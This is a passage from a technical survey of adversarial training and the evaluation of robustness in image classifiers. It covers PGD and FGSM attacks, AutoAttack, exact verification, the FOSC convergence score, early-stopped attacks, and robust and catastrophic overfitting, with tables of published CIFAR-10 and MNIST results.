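For the small PGD-trained network, the attack understates the error by only 0.71 percentage points, but this means it misses one in eight vulnerable images. For the certified networks, the shortfall grows with the radius, to almost ten points at ε = 0.4. Each of these rows describes a separately trained network, so more than the radius changes between rows. Tjeng and colleagues also find that PGD is most likely to fail on an image whose nearest adversarial example is almost ε away. Adversarial examples probably occupy only a small part of the ball around such an image, so the attack can easily miss them.

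The evidence is weakest for the networks that matter most here. The networks in the second and third rows have the same architecture, but the solver took 3.5 seconds per image on the certified one and 136 seconds on the PGD-trained one, where it still left 3% of test images undecided. The largest network in the table misclassifies almost three quarters of clean CIFAR-10 images, so it is a poor stand-in for a useful classifier.

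Marro and Lombardi use the same solver to find the true nearest adversarial example for about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compare its distance from the original image with that of the nearest example found by a pool of seven attacks, which includes PGD, FGSM and plain random noise. Across 18 small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, the pool overestimates the distance by an average of 4.09% for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. They know of only one earlier comparison of this kind, by Carlini and colleagues in 2017, which covered one attack and 90 MNIST images on a network with about 20,000 parameters.

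These distances can be consistent with miss rates of 12% and 43%, even though they look much better. An attack that overestimates every distance by 4% misses at radius ε only on images whose nearest adversarial example lies between about 0.96ε and ε. If many images fall in that band, small errors in distance produce many misses. A pool of seven attacks is also stronger than PGD alone. Finally, Marro and Lombardi had to leave out the cases in which the solver did not prove its answer optimal, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and these may also be the hardest for the attacks.

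The shortfall can even make the less robust of two networks look more robust under PGD. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks (2020)* studies networks whose weights and activations take only two values, which makes exact verification faster. At a fixed test radius, networks trained with larger perturbations had higher verified accuracy but lower accuracy under PGD than those trained with smaller ones.

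Exact solvers are also limited because they analyze a mathematical network rather than the program that runs it. *No Soundness in the Real World (2025)* demonstrates this with MNIST networks designed to fail by responding to details of computer arithmetic. One classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and current verifiers do not cover all the ways such a network can run. In an ordinary network, rounding should matter mainly for images very close to a decision boundary, so it is unlikely to explain the gaps in the table.

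### Stronger attacks on larger networks

When exact solvers can't handle a network, the best available comparison is a stronger attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss called DLR, described below. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest adversarial example. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

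AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks from published papers on robust models. For the other network, its figure was 0.03 percentage points higher. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten points. The drops were much smaller for the two networks of Mądry and colleagues, as the following accuracies show.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
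|---|---|---|
| None | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| Originally reported | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| APGD, DLR | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 93.69% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| All four | 88.50% | 44.04% |

On CIFAR-10, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point, and the random search does much worse. This supports the conjecture that different gradient-based attacks reach about the same result. On MNIST, however, the random search beats all three, which confirms that gradient-based attacks miss some perturbations that fool the network. This does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients.

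Croce and Hein also compare losses, which bear more directly on ν. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on the same two networks, using 1,000 test images for each network and seven fixed step sizes. With every step size, the average cross-entropy levelled off below the value that APGD reached. So even on the networks that inspired the conjecture, an attack that makes better use of the same gradients can reach a higher loss than the one at which PGD levels off.

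*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* tests an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.03 with both APGD, a projected-gradient attack, and PWCF, a constrained-optimization solver. APGD with two different losses lowers accuracy from 90.81% to 67.33%, PWCF alone lowers it to 68.17%, and the two together lower it to 67.26%. Adding PWCF thus finds adversarial examples for only another 0.07% of the images. Agreement between two different algorithms is better evidence than agreement among restarts of one, although APGD and PWCF both follow gradients and could miss the same isolated maximum.

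AutoAttack comes close to the worst case on an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues. At least 93.32% of test images provably withstand every perturbation up to ε = 0.3 on this network. Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 93.96%, so it fails to find existing adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images. APGD with cross-entropy reduces accuracy only to 95.32%, up to two points above the true value. Zhang and colleagues trained the network to make such a proof possible, and for most networks the provable limit is much looser. On the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues examined, the best approximate verifier could guarantee less than half of the true distance to the nearest adversarial example in the ℓ∞ norm.

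### How PGD fails

The simplest cause of failure is a badly chosen step size. Suppose that along one coordinate the loss peaks at δ = 3 and the attack starts at −8 with steps of size 2. It reaches 2 and then alternates between 4 and 2, because every step of the sign method has the same length. Smaller steps would get closer to the peak, but the attack might end before it gets there.

APGD begins with large steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22 of 100 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was the same at both. After halving, it continues from the best perturbation found so far. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks, but the average improvement was small.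 Mean robust accuracy was 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step version and 54.00% under APGD.

The result also depends on the number of steps, and no single limit suits every image. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* ran APGD for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and found that AutoAttack's default limit of 100 often ended the search too early. Plotting the loss against the number of steps shows whether the loss was still rising when the attack stopped. PWCF also tests whether its result is close to a stationary point, so users can see which runs need more time. FOSC provides a similar test for PGD. These tests can reveal an unfinished attack, but they cannot show that a finished one has found the maximum, because flat regions and lower local maxima also pass.

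Changing the loss has a larger effect than changing the step size. If z_i is the network's score for class i and p_i the resulting probability, the input gradient of the cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum over the other classes of p_i∇z_i.

As the probability p_y of the correct class approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm until the computer rounds it to zero. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 12. The other class then has a probability of about 0.000006, and the attack works normally. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves every decision unchanged, but the lead becomes 120 and the probability about 10⁻⁵², which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then also zero, and PGD cannot change the input. The text classifiers with 99.97% average confidence are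 a milder case of this miscalibration.

The effect also occurs at full scale, in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Its accuracy is 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 40.22% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein found that almost all entries of its input gradient were exactly zero, and that dividing the scores by a constant before running PGD made the attack much more effective. Counting the zeros in the gradient and repeating the attack with rescaled scores are therefore two checks that need little computation.

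The DLR loss avoids the problem by using a ratio of score differences:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The DLR loss is a ratio of score differences, so it stays the same when every score is multiplied by ten or a constant is added to every score. It is positive only if the network misclassifies the input. Over the 43 networks, switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%, over six times the drop from the better step size. Much of the drop from switching losses comes from networks on which cross-entropy fails badly. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the difference is half a percentage point.

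Saturation is one form of gradient masking, and other forms can make gradient-based attacks fail whatever loss they use. The standard test is to run an attack that ignores gradients, which should do worse than PGD if the gradients are informative. On a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the two versions of APGD reduced it only to 39.99% and 32.34% and FAB found no adversarial examples. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, so Square Attack missed some images on which another attack succeeded. By the same test, gradients are slightly misleading on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where Square Attack reduces accuracy two points further than any of the other attacks.

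### The gap during training

AutoAttack and exact solvers assess a finished model, but the convergence bound depends on the attack used in training, which is much weaker. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with a seven-step attack. This attack fools the finished network on 37.3% of test images, not counting those it already misclassifies. A twenty-step attack fools it on 41.5%, so the training attack misses at least a tenth of the vulnerable images. On MNIST, where training uses 40 steps from one start, the training attack misses at least two fifths.

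A better evaluation attack corrects a network's reported robust accuracy without changing the network or the gradients used to train it. If the reported accuracy falls from 47% to 44%, the training steps were not necessarily wrong. A thorough evaluation that confirms the network's robustness also does not show that the training attack came close to the worst-case loss, since training may succeed with imperfect gradients.

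The gap on the finished network may also differ from the average gap during training, which the bound uses. Each outer step lowers the loss at the perturbation the attack found. The remaining high losses are more likely to be at perturbations the attack tends to miss, so its gap can grow during training. The collapse that sometimes follows one-step training is an extreme case of this.

Measuring ν exactly at every update is impractical even for very small networks. The solver of Tjeng and colleagues needs 3.69 seconds per image for the network with 400 ReLUs, so one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 61 hours. It also answers a slightly different question. It can find the largest possible lead M of a wrong class over the correct one, but cross-entropy depends on the scores of all classes. With ten classes, M places the robust loss of an example only within a range:

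ln(1 + eᴹ) ≤ φ ≤ ln(1 + 9eᴹ).

The lower limit applies when a single wrong class has a high score, and the upper limit when all nine wrong classes tie. At M = 0, for instance, φ lies between 0.69 and 2.30, a range far too wide to reveal an inner gap of 0.02.

A longer attack gives a more practical estimate. One can pause training at parameters θ, attack a sample of training images with both the usual seven steps and a long run with many restarts, and compare the average losses. If the short attack reaches 1.20 and the long one 1.35, the short attack's average loss is at least 0.15 below the worst case.

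## Measures of attack quality and the robustness of the trained model

Comparing the usual attack with a much longer one gives an estimate of the inner gap ν, but this takes too much computation to repeat at every update. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), a score that needs only one input gradient. They used it to study whether better inner maximization during training produces a more robust model. The convergence bounds suggest it should, because their last term shrinks with ν. In experiments, training with very short attacks produces less robust models, but the gains are small beyond about eight steps. Some researchers report better results when they weaken the attack.

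### The first-order stationary condition

Let δ̂ be the perturbation that the attack has reached and ∇ₓ the input gradient of the loss there. FOSC is the largest increase in loss that this gradient predicts for a move to any other allowed perturbation:

c = max over δ in S of (δ − δ̂) · ∇ₓ

The score is never negative, because staying at δ̂ gives zero. For the ℓ∞ ball it has a closed form. The product expands to δ · ∇ₓ − δ̂ · ∇ₓ, and only the first term depends on δ. That term is a sum over coordinates, so it is largest when each coordinate of δ equals ε times the sign of its slope. Each coordinate then contributes ε times the absolute value of its slope, which gives

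c = ε‖∇ₓ‖₁ − δ̂ · ∇ₓ.

With ε = 1, a gradient of (3, −1) and a perturbation of (1, 0.5), the first term is 4 and the second is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so c = 1.5. The first coordinate contributes nothing to c because it is already at the end of its range where the linearized loss is highest. The second can still move 1.5, from 0.5 to −1, along a slope of size 1, so it contributes all 1.5. At (1, −1), with the same gradient, both terms are 4 and c = 0.

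Each coordinate contributes to the score the size of its slope times its distance from the end of its range where the loss is higher. The score is therefore zero at a maximum in a corner of the ball, where the length of the gradient would be a misleading measure of convergence.

FOSC is a form of the Frank–Wolfe gap, which comes from a 1956 method for constrained optimization. A Frank–Wolfe attack moves part of the way from δ̂ towards the corner that attains the maximum in the definition of c, so it stays in the ball without projection. On CIFAR-10, training with this attack gives about the same robustness as training with PGD for the same number of steps, at least when tested with 50-step PGD.

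If the loss is concave in δ, its graph lies on or below the tangent at δ̂. The true maximum then exceeds the loss at δ̂ by at most c, so ν ≤ c and a low score guarantees a small gap. Network losses are not concave in general, so the score can be far below or far above the gap.

### Low scores far from the maximum

The two-pixel image from the first section has a lower local maximum at the corner (−8, 8). The slopes there are −0.02 and 0.05, and both point out of the square, so c = 0 even though the gap is 0.16. FOSC is also zero at a minimum inside the ball. For example, if the loss is θ₁ + 2δθ₂ + δ² and θ₂ = 0, the loss is flat at δ = 0, which is the worst choice an attacker could make.

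The score c can also overestimate the gap. At (8, 8), the FGSM perturbation for the two-pixel image, c is 0.8 but the gap is only 0.48. A linear estimate from the gradient gives a loss of 1.72 at the opposite corner, where the actual loss is 0.44.

FOSC can also mislead when a network is confident, because it shrinks with the input gradient as the cross-entropy saturates. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's lead in score varies linearly across the ball, from 12 at one corner to −8 at the opposite one. At the first corner, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.000006. The slope of the loss is the slope of the lead multiplied by this probability, so c is 20 × 0.000006, or about 0.0001, even though the loss is about 8 below its maximum. A PGD attack would still move in the right direction from there, but a program that treated the low c as convergence would stop it.

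Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant therefore changes FOSC but not the network's decisions. Dividing c by its maximum for a given gradient, 2ε‖∇ₓ‖₁, would remove this dependence on scale. The result is 0.19 for the first example, with the gradient (3, −1), and 1, the worst possible value, for the confident network. Wang and colleagues use c without this division.

### Scores and robustness across training runs

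Wang and colleagues first tested whether FOSC tracks the strength of an attack. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, attacked the test images in the same way, and sorted the results by FOSC into 20 groups from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher loss, and both relations were close to linear.

This result compares different images, which may differ both in how easy they are to attack and in how far the attack has converged. The researchers also followed 20 individual images through the steps of the attack. FOSC fell towards zero on all of them, while the losses levelled off at very different values. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage of FOSC, because zero has the same meaning for every image. The losses need not agree, though, since the worst-case loss itself varies from image to image. A FOSC near zero means the attack has nearly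 stopped increasing the loss, but it doesn't measure how much higher another maximum might be.

They next trained networks using 20 attack steps and step sizes between ε and ε/8, then tested each network against several PGD attacks. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks. These networks also had the most FOSC scores near zero in the last epoch of training, while the distribution of losses barely differed between runs. When the researchers instead fixed the step size at ε/6 and varied the number of steps from 10 to 40, robustness and FOSC both stayed nearly the same. They explain that twelve steps of ε/6 can cross the full width of the ball, so further steps add little.

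They conclude that FOSC indicates final robustness more reliably than the loss does, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. It is a controlled test of step size, since the researchers varied only that part of the attack. They did not set FOSC but measured it at the end, on perturbations computed against networks that already differed, so the score reflects the network as well as the attack. A network with a smoother loss may be both more robust and easier to attack to convergence. The similar loss distributions do not establish their conclusion either, because the loss at the attack's perturbation is φ − ν, and two networks can have the same value of φ − ν with different gaps.

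### Weak attacks at the start of training

With ten-step attacks, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 of training than at epochs 60 and 100 of 120. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network overfits to strong attacks early in training. A simpler explanation is that a barely trained network responds weakly to its input. Since the FOSC value c is at most 2ε‖∇ₓ‖₁, small input gradients keep it low however poor the attack is.

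To test their interpretation, they replaced PGD with FGSM in the first 20 epochs and left the remaining 100 unchanged. The final network was more robust, which is evidence that a weak early attack can help. Late in training, over 35% of the training perturbations had FOSC scores between 0 and 0.1, compared with under 30% when PGD was used throughout. Both runs used the same attack by then, so the better scores must come from the network. This confirms that FOSC does not measure the attack alone.

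The researchers turned this finding into a dynamic schedule. At epoch t, the attack on an image stops as soon as its score is no higher than

c_t = max(c_max · (1 − t/T′), 0).

For CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100, so the threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100 on. Checking whether an attack meets the threshold takes little extra computation, because the next attack step needs the same input gradient. Each attack takes at most ten steps, the fixed number used in standard adversarial training.

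The table compares this schedule with standard training and with curriculum training, an earlier method by Cai and colleagues that increases the number of attack steps in stages. C&W is a 30-step attack with a different loss.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | Standard | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight layers | Curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
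| Eight layers | Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide ResNet | Standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide ResNet | Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide ResNet | Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

On the small network, dynamic training mostly improves clean accuracy, which rises by almost six points. Of the images classified correctly without an attack, about 60% are still classified correctly under PGD-20 after standard training and 59% after dynamic training. The schedule thus makes the network more accurate, but no harder to fool on the images it gets right. Clean accuracy also explains most of dynamic training's lead under attacks built on another network (72.02% to 65.60%), since these attacks lower the accuracy of either network by less than a point.

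The Wide ResNet results are more favourable. Clean accuracy falls by about two points, while accuracy rises by almost three points under PGD-20 but only half a point under C&W. The standard figures also come from Mądry and colleagues' published results rather than a matched run. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD-20 improves by 0.65 points.

The dynamic schedule only shortens the standard attack, so these gains cannot come from a stronger search at given parameters. They suggest that less inner maximization can be better early in training. Wang and colleagues conjecture that very hard examples at the start keep the network from learning useful features.

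In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested another way of starting gently by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius that grew from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.44%, 48.17% and 48.48%, respectively, compared with 48.51% when the full radius was used throughout. This does not contradict the FGSM result, because using a smaller radius differs from searching the full radius less thoroughly. But it gives reason to doubt that gentle starts help in general, especially since the eight-layer network in the other experiment had low clean accuracy to begin with.

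### A convergence theorem based on FOSC

Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for their schedule. They assume that the gradients of the loss change at a bounded rate, that batch sampling adds noise of variance at most σ², and that the loss is μ-strongly concave in δ. With strong concavity, FOSC limits the distance to the unique maximizer δ*. The loss at δ* satisfies

φ(θ) ≤ g(θ, δ̂) + (δ* − δ̂) · ∇ₓ − (μ/2)|δ* − δ̂|².

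The middle term on the right is at most c, so c ≥ ν + (μ/2)|δ* − δ̂|². Strong concavity also makes ν at least (μ/2)|δ* − δ̂|². Combining the two gives

|δ̂ − δ*| ≤ √(c/μ).

If the parameter gradient changes by at most M per unit of δ, its error is at most M√(c/μ). This bound replaces the gap in the earlier gradient-error bound with the FOSC value c, which has the advantage of being computable.

The theorem states that if FOSC is at most c at every outer step, then over T steps with a suitable learning rate the average squared length of ∇φ is at most

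4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2M²c/μ.

Here Δ is the initial robust loss minus its minimum, and L bounds how fast ∇φ changes. The first term goes to zero as training gets longer, but the second remains, like the floor in the bounds based on ν.

The theorem cannot explain why weak early attacks help, because such attacks make this second term larger. The proof adds up the errors of all steps, so the term depends on the average score. The schedule's thresholds average 0.21 over 120 epochs, whereas attacks that converged fully at every step would average zero. The algorithm also does not enforce the theorem's condition. An attack ends after ten steps whether or not it has reached the threshold, and after epoch 100 the threshold is zero, which few attacks will reach exactly.

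The assumption of strong concavity is a more serious problem, because it rules out the cases in which FOSC is misleading. A strongly concave loss has no lower local maxima and no minima inside the ball, and a low FOSC score implies that the attack's loss is close to the maximum. The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is never strongly concave. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU and max-pooling units violate the assumptions of Danskin's theorem, and they cite work on very wide networks to justify assuming smoothness. For strong concavity, they cite results in distributionally robust optimization, a related problem in which an adversary shifts the whole distribution of the data.

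### More attack steps in training

A direct way to test the value of inner maximization is to change only the training attack and evaluate every resulting model with a much stronger attack. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, as part of a study of more than 150 models. They trained a Wide ResNet with 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with and without 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier. For each setting they trained two models, chose the better one on validation images, and tested it with a combination of long attacks.

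In the table, step sizes are in pixel levels, and the reach is the number of steps times the step size. The ball is 16 levels wide.

| Steps | Step size | Reach | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
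| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 29 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Robust accuracy rises with every increase in the number of steps in both columns. The largest jump is from one step to two, perhaps because of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can occur in one-step training. Going from two steps to sixteen adds only 3.6 points without the extra images and 4.9 with them. Going from ten to sixteen adds about half a point, roughly twice the spread of 0.23 to 0.25 points that Gowal and colleagues found when they repeated the ten-step training ten times. They describe the benefit of more than ten steps as insignificant.

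The first three attacks have the same reach, so they differ only in how often they recompute the gradient. Doubling the steps from two to four at this reach adds just 0.16 points without extra images and 1.56 with them. The next doubling adds 2.14 and 2.44 points, but it also extends the reach from 10 to 14 levels, so some of that gain may come from perturbations that get closer to the edge of the ball rather than from a more accurate path.

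A second study, *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020), used a PGD-type attack and reduced the step size as the number of steps grew. Training with about five steps worked as well as training with 30. This agrees with the finding that dividing a fixed reach into more steps has only a small effect.

For one-step training at ε = 8/255, *Fast is better than free* (2020) varied the step size. Robustness improved up to a step of 10/255. Larger steps brought no further benefit or made the model overfit to the attack. If the loss were linear in the input, the strongest perturbation would be at a corner of the allowed cube, and a step from a random start must be at least 16/255 to be sure of reaching it. A step of 10/255 reaches the corner's value in only about five eighths of the coordinates. So the step size that would solve the linear problem exactly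 is not the best one for training.

### Stronger attacks that train weaker models

The loss that the attack maximizes also matters. Most training programs use cross-entropy for both the attack and the outer step. The attack can instead use the margin loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct one, which earlier work had found to speed up convergence. Gowal and colleagues found that a model trained with margin-loss attacks was slightly more accurate than one trained with cross-entropy attacks under a 40-step PGD attack with the margin loss (54.72% against 53.87%), but less accurate under a stronger combination of attacks (48.79% against 50.80%). With extra training images, the margin-trained model's accuracy was 61.53% under the weaker test and 55.18% under the stronger one.

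Gowal and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, which the margin attack seems to make more likely. Training with an attack that converges faster can thus produce a less robust model. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inner gap, because the outer step lowers cross-entropy, and the perturbation with the highest margin loss may not have the highest cross-entropy.

They obtained a different result with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty on how much a perturbation changes the predicted probabilities. The standard attack in TRADES maximizes that penalty. When the attack maximized cross-entropy instead, robust accuracy rose from 51.91% to 52.76%, even though the attack no longer targeted the penalty in the training loss. With extra images, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 59.45% to 58.98%.

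Enlarging the training radius also makes the perturbations stronger, but it changes the inner problem rather than solving the original one more accurately. When Gowal and colleagues trained with a radius 1.2 times as large and tested at the original one, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%. Doubling the number of attack steps from 8 to 16 gave a similar gain. Therefore, when training with a stronger attack produces a more robust model, the cause may not be a smaller inner gap.

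### Stopping the attack at the first mistake

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposes friendly adversarial training, which deliberately does not maximize the loss. It runs PGD until the network misclassifies the perturbed image, then takes τ further steps and stops. The attack ends at the first misclassification when τ = 0, and the method is ordinary PGD training when τ equals the maximum number of steps.

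"Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger" (Zhang et al., 2020) argues that late PGD steps push an image deep into another class's region, so the network has to fit examples from different classes that are mixed together. In an experiment with two CIFAR-10 classes, the seventh-layer outputs of a small network were separated by class for clean images but heavily mixed under PGD-20. They were much less mixed when the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

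The theoretical case for stopping the attack early takes robust accuracy as the goal, rather than minimizing φ. For robust accuracy, a perturbation that barely causes a mistake counts as much as the worst one. Zhang and colleagues bound the robust error by the average loss on clean images plus the average loss at the perturbations their method aims for, provided that the loss is at least 1 on every misclassified input. The bound holds for perturbations that just cross the decision boundary as well as for the maximizers, however large the inner gap. The method runs the full search only for images that the network still classifies correctly, and the average number of attack steps grows during training as mistakes become harder to find.

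Zhang and colleagues varied τ on two networks, with five training runs per setting. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ grew, while robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off at about τ = 2. For a Wide ResNet at ε = 8/255, their method reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% under PGD-20, compared with the published 87.30% and 45.80% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Training at twice the radius gave 87.00% and 49.86%. For a ResNet-18, standard training broke down when the training radius exceeded about 15 levels, while stopping at the first mistake continued to work, so a thorough inner maximization seems to harm training at such large radii.

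Their tests used FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks. Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, using the same ResNet-18 and training settings for every run. The three early-stopped versions raise τ by one at each of two epochs.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Early stop, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
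| Early stop, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Early stop, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Stopping early raises clean accuracy by three to four points. Measured robustness falls by less than one point under PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. PGD-10 overstates the robustness of every model, and by more for models trained on weaker attacks. The original evaluation of the dynamic schedule used only FGSM, PGD and C&W, so it could overstate robustness in the same way.

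Stopping attacks early during training does not rule out a competitive result. Pang and colleagues list a Wide ResNet trained this way by Zhang and colleagues with 53.51% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues' own TRADES network of the same architecture, trained with full attacks, reached 53.80%. But the two networks come from different training programs, and such differences can outweigh the effect of the attack. For example, Pang and colleagues found that raising weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased a Wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. That gain is larger than the one Gowal and colleagues got by going from two attack steps to sixteen. Published methods use both weight decay values, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the attack.

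### Robust overfitting

The convergence bounds all concern the robust loss on training images, but robust accuracy is measured on test images. In adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images can keep falling while, after some point, the model makes more mistakes on attacked test images. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described this problem, known as robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). The robust test error typically starts rising soon after a cut in the learning rate, which first lowers it briefly. By the end of training, it was 8.2 percentage points above its lowest value on CIFAR-10 and 22.8 points above it on the much larger ImageNet.

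In ordinary training, test loss usually keeps falling along with training loss, so people train for as long as they can. With adversarial training, even a perfect inner maximization and a guaranteed decrease in φ at every step would not prevent the rise in test error, because φ covers only perturbations of the training images. Better optimization could even make test error start rising earlier.

Robust overfitting also complicates the experiments on attack strength. The loss of 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 is larger than any difference in the step-count table except those involving one-step training. If two runs begin to overfit at different times, comparing their final models mixes the effects of the attack and the stopping point. Wang and colleagues trained for a fixed 120 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 60 and 100, and reported the final networks, so part of the advantage of weak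 early attacks may come from reduced overfitting. Gowal and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring robust accuracy on separate validation images throughout training and keeping the best parameters from each run.

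## Single-step training and the sudden loss of robustness

Robust overfitting is gradual, but a network trained with a one-step attack can lose robustness much faster, even on the training images. The clearest case is the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The training loss would not show this failure because it is computed on FGSM examples.

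The 95.1% is also higher than the network's clean accuracy of 90.3%. A working attack cannot raise accuracy, so FGSM must be moving some misclassified images to points where the network classifies them correctly. Mądry and colleagues call this behaviour label leaking and explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, to which the network can overfit. The attack uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the pattern of signs can reveal the label. At smaller radii, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so FGSM is then a reasonable attack to train on.

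### How an update can make the attack fail

FGSM takes its direction from the gradient of the network in training, so every update changes the attack as well as the loss. A loss with one parameter and one perturbation coordinate shows what can go wrong:

g(θ, δ) = 1 + δ + θ(4δ − 5δ²), with δ in [−1, 1] and θ ≥ 0.

The clean image, at δ = 0, has a loss of 1 for every θ, and every negative δ has a lower loss. The slope at the clean image is 1 + 4θ, which is positive, so FGSM always returns δ = 1, where the loss is 2 − θ. Each outer step with learning rate η therefore raises θ by η and lowers the training loss by η.

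At θ = 0 the loss is linear in δ, so FGSM finds the true maximum. The loss curves as θ grows, and once θ exceeds 1/6 the maximum moves from the end of the interval to an interior point, δ = (1 + 4θ)/(10θ).

| θ | Loss under FGSM | Robust loss φ | Inner gap ν | Worst δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
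| 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.63 | 2.13 | 0.47 |

FGSM training lowers the robust loss until θ = 0.25. After that, every step raises it, while the training loss keeps falling at the same rate. Above θ = 1, the FGSM example has a lower loss than the clean image, which is the pattern that explains the 95.1%. Training with exact maximizers would settle at θ = 0.25, where φ has its minimum. The maximizer is unique for every θ, so ties do not cause this failure.

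In the example, the outer step holds δ = 1 constant and lowers the loss there. The loss at δ = 0.5 rises as a side effect, and training never evaluates it. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the mechanism as a model learning to fool FGSM by making its own gradient useless to the attack. This wording suggests an aim that the update does not have.

The convergence theorem of Jin and colleagues does not cover this problem because it assumes a fixed upper bound on the gap. FGSM on this loss has no such bound because the gap depends on θ, and training moves θ to where the gap is larger. A small gap measured early in training therefore does not bound the gap later.

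### The discovery of catastrophic overfitting

Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255, varying the attack's starting point, its step size, and whether training stopped early. The last column gives accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
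|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Clean image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random, training stopped early | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% |

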